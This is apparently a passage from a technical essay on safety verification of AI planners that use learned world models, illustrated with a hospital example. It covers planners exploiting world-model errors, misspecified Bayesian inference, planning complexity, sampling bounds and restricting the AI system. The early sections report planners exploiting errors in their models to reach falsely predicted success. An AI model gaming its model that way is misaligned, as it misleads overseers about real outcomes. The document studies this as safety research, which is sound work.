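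In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner's world model predicted success for some grasps that failed. For example, when a simulated robot arm missed a cube, the model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm. Retraining the model on such failures raised the success rate in one difficult setting from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent. A hospital couldn't collect failures this way without putting patients at risk.

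How severely planners exploit errors in their world models varies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners were too optimistic, and more so when they looked further ahead. The paper attributes this optimism to its method of estimating future rewards, and reports no evidence that its combined planner exploited the model more than simple sampling did.

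*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem can't be avoided entirely. It calls a model exploitable if the model prefers one policy to another while the real environment has the opposite ranking. If the available policies include every small variation of some policy, any model that doesn't rank them all correctly is exploitable, leaving aside trivial cases in which every policy scores the same. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. It doesn't establish that the reversed preference is large, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before the reversal may exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

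$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the safe horizon is 10.6 steps. If ten components each have an error of 0.001 and their errors add up to 0.01, the horizon shrinks to 3.7 steps.

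Several remedies make the planner more cautious. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes methods that steer policies away from situations where the model is uncertain. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues average the scores of three separately trained models and subtract points where they disagree. In the hospital example, averaging three models with independent errors would cut the planner's error rate when choosing among ten alternatives from 50 to 9 per cent. Real models share training data, so the improvement is smaller. In a block-pushing task, the success rate rose from 89.6 per cent with one model to 92.0 per cent with three, while using one model to evaluate three times as many plans gave only 89.3 per cent.

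A model may be confidently wrong where it has little data, so *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measures data coverage directly. Its method accepts a plan only if the plan's predicted advantage exceeds a penalty, which is the model's estimated error multiplied by a measure of how far the plan departs from the recorded actions. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed this test fell short of the best available by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. Good decisions could not be identified by how realistic the predicted video looked. When a plan fails for lack of coverage, the method collects new data on the missing actions. But the more domains a plan combines, the less likely it is that anyone has recorded that combination.

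### A truth outside every model

Suppose the hospital has two power lines, and its engineers assume that each fails with the same unknown probability $p$ every month, independently of the other. In reality, both lines cross the same bridge and always fail together, with probability 0.1 each month. Each line therefore fails in a tenth of all months, so Bayesian learning settles on $p = 0.1$. The model then gives a probability of 0.01 that both lines fail in the same month, which is ten times too low.

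More data would not correct this. The uncertainty about $p$ falls from about 0.02 after 100 months to about 0.002 after 10,000 months, so the engineers become more confident in the wrong answer. In the records, the lines fail together every time, but no value of $p$ can represent that.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that Bayesian learning normally approaches whichever candidate model is closest to the truth, where closeness is measured by comparing the probabilities that the model and the truth give to the data. If none of the candidates is true, the usual intervals around the estimate may also contain the right value less often than they should. Learning can go even more wrong when there are infinitely many candidates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case in which the learner forever puts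 most of its confidence in bad models, although it keeps changing which one.

Each added domain makes it more likely that the set of models omits the true one. A combined set contains the true model only if each component's set contains the truth about that component and someone has considered every link that matters. Overlooking a single link, such as a shared bridge, is enough to break this condition. That would void a certificate from the method of Khanzadeh and colleagues and undermine Bengio's hope that a learner will approach the right probabilities as data increase.

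Jewson reviews several ways to limit the damage. One raises each model's probability of the data to a power below 1, so that the learner treats the evidence as weaker. With a power of 1/4, 10,000 months count as 2,500 and the uncertainty about $p$ doubles, but the estimate stays at 0.1 and the learner still greatly underestimates the chance of a joint failure. Another tests how the conclusion changes if, with some small probability, something outside the model happens. With a probability of 0.05, the chance of a joint failure ranges from 0.0095 to 0.0595, which excludes the true value of 0.1. Raising the probability to 0.1 widens the range enough to include the true value. Someone has to choose this probability, just as someone has to choose the set of possibilities for worst-case methods such as infra-Bayesianism.

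The simplest remedy, comparing the model's predictions with the records, works best here. The model predicts a joint failure in one month out of a hundred, but the records show joint failures in ten. Engineers who see the difference will discover that the lines aren't independent and can add the bridge to the model. The comparison works only for events that have already happened often enough to count, so it offers little protection against a rare combination of failures in several domains.

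### The cost of proof and simulation

If each of the ten components has ten yes-or-no facts, the combined model has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. The ACAS X computation took about ten minutes for up to ten million states. At that speed, the computation for the hospital would take over two billion billion years.

The model's description can still be short, because people can write a few rules for each fact instead of listing every state. Computer scientists have therefore studied how hard it is to plan from such descriptions. The results below come from *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), both of which first appeared in the 1990s.

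| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a good enough plan exists when actions have random results | EXP-complete |
| The same, for plans of limited length | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning with certain results but no observations | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, when each action has one precondition and one effect | NP-complete |
| Finding the best policy over an unlimited future when the agent sees only part of the state | Undecidable |

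"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can solve every case. For EXP-complete problems, the worst-case running time provably grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Mathematicians believe the same of PSPACE-complete and NP-complete problems but haven't proved it. Experiments don't avoid these limits. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention within the available resources would distinguish two candidate models is also NP-complete.

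These results apply to the hardest cases of a general problem. They don't rule out fast methods for a particular hospital whose components have few links, or for plans that only have to be good enough. They are also about finding a plan, whereas a verifier may only have to check a proof that the AI system supplies.

Simulation doesn't have to visit every state either. As in Skalse's chess example, 3,000 independent rollouts without harm are enough for an upper limit of about 0.001 on the probability of harm, whether the model has a thousand states or $10^{30}$. Each rollout takes longer as the model grows, but the number needed depends only on how small a risk we want to rule out. A limit of one in a million requires about three million harmless rollouts.

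Sampling is less useful when the model lists what people might do without assigning probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no decisions by staff and suppliers can combine in about a million ways, and the verifier has to find the worst combination, which random rollouts may never include.

### Reasons to expect a smaller problem

Real systems may have far fewer links than the number of pairs suggests. If each of fifty components affects or depends on only three others, there are 75 links instead of 1,225. Components can also interact through a shared variable. The number of people fit for work affects the hospital's staffing, its suppliers and the bus service, so modellers can link each of them to that number instead of to each other. The number of links then grows in proportion to the number of components. This considerably weakens the argument from counting pairs, although modellers still have to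 establish that the other links are absent.

Learned models may also reuse what they learned in training, as a Qwen model did in other text domains and Dreamer 4 did in unfamiliar scenery. But the hospital's domains have much less in common with each other than those did.

Restricting the AI system is a stronger answer, because it can remove whole components from the model. If the hospital's system may only suggest orders from an approved list, and a pharmacist decides on each dose, a safety case for the orders needs much less detail about patients' bodies. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. A pump that cannot deliver more than a safe dose per hour would be one example.

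A model of a restricted system also needs to be accurate only where the system's plans depend on it. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state can't stay within a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For the tank's flood probability of 0.1, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on the relevant goals up to depth 101 must have an estimate within 0.017 of the true value. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a looser bound of 0.045 and requires competence on all goals. However, the procedure needs a value for the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent understands a transition people have already measured but can't supply a missing measurement.

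The last argument is that safety needs only a conservative bound, not an accurate prediction. If the hospital stores enough fuel for the longest credible power cut, its verifier can assume that the grid may fail at any moment instead of modelling it in detail. This reduces several of the difficulties, because a component that may do anything within a limit has no hidden causal structure for a planner to exploit.

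But caution compounds across components, just as errors do. If a medicine passes through ten stages of supply and each stage adds a 10 per cent margin to what the next one requests, the first stage has to produce 2.6 times the expected need. With fifty stages, it has to produce 117 times the expected need.
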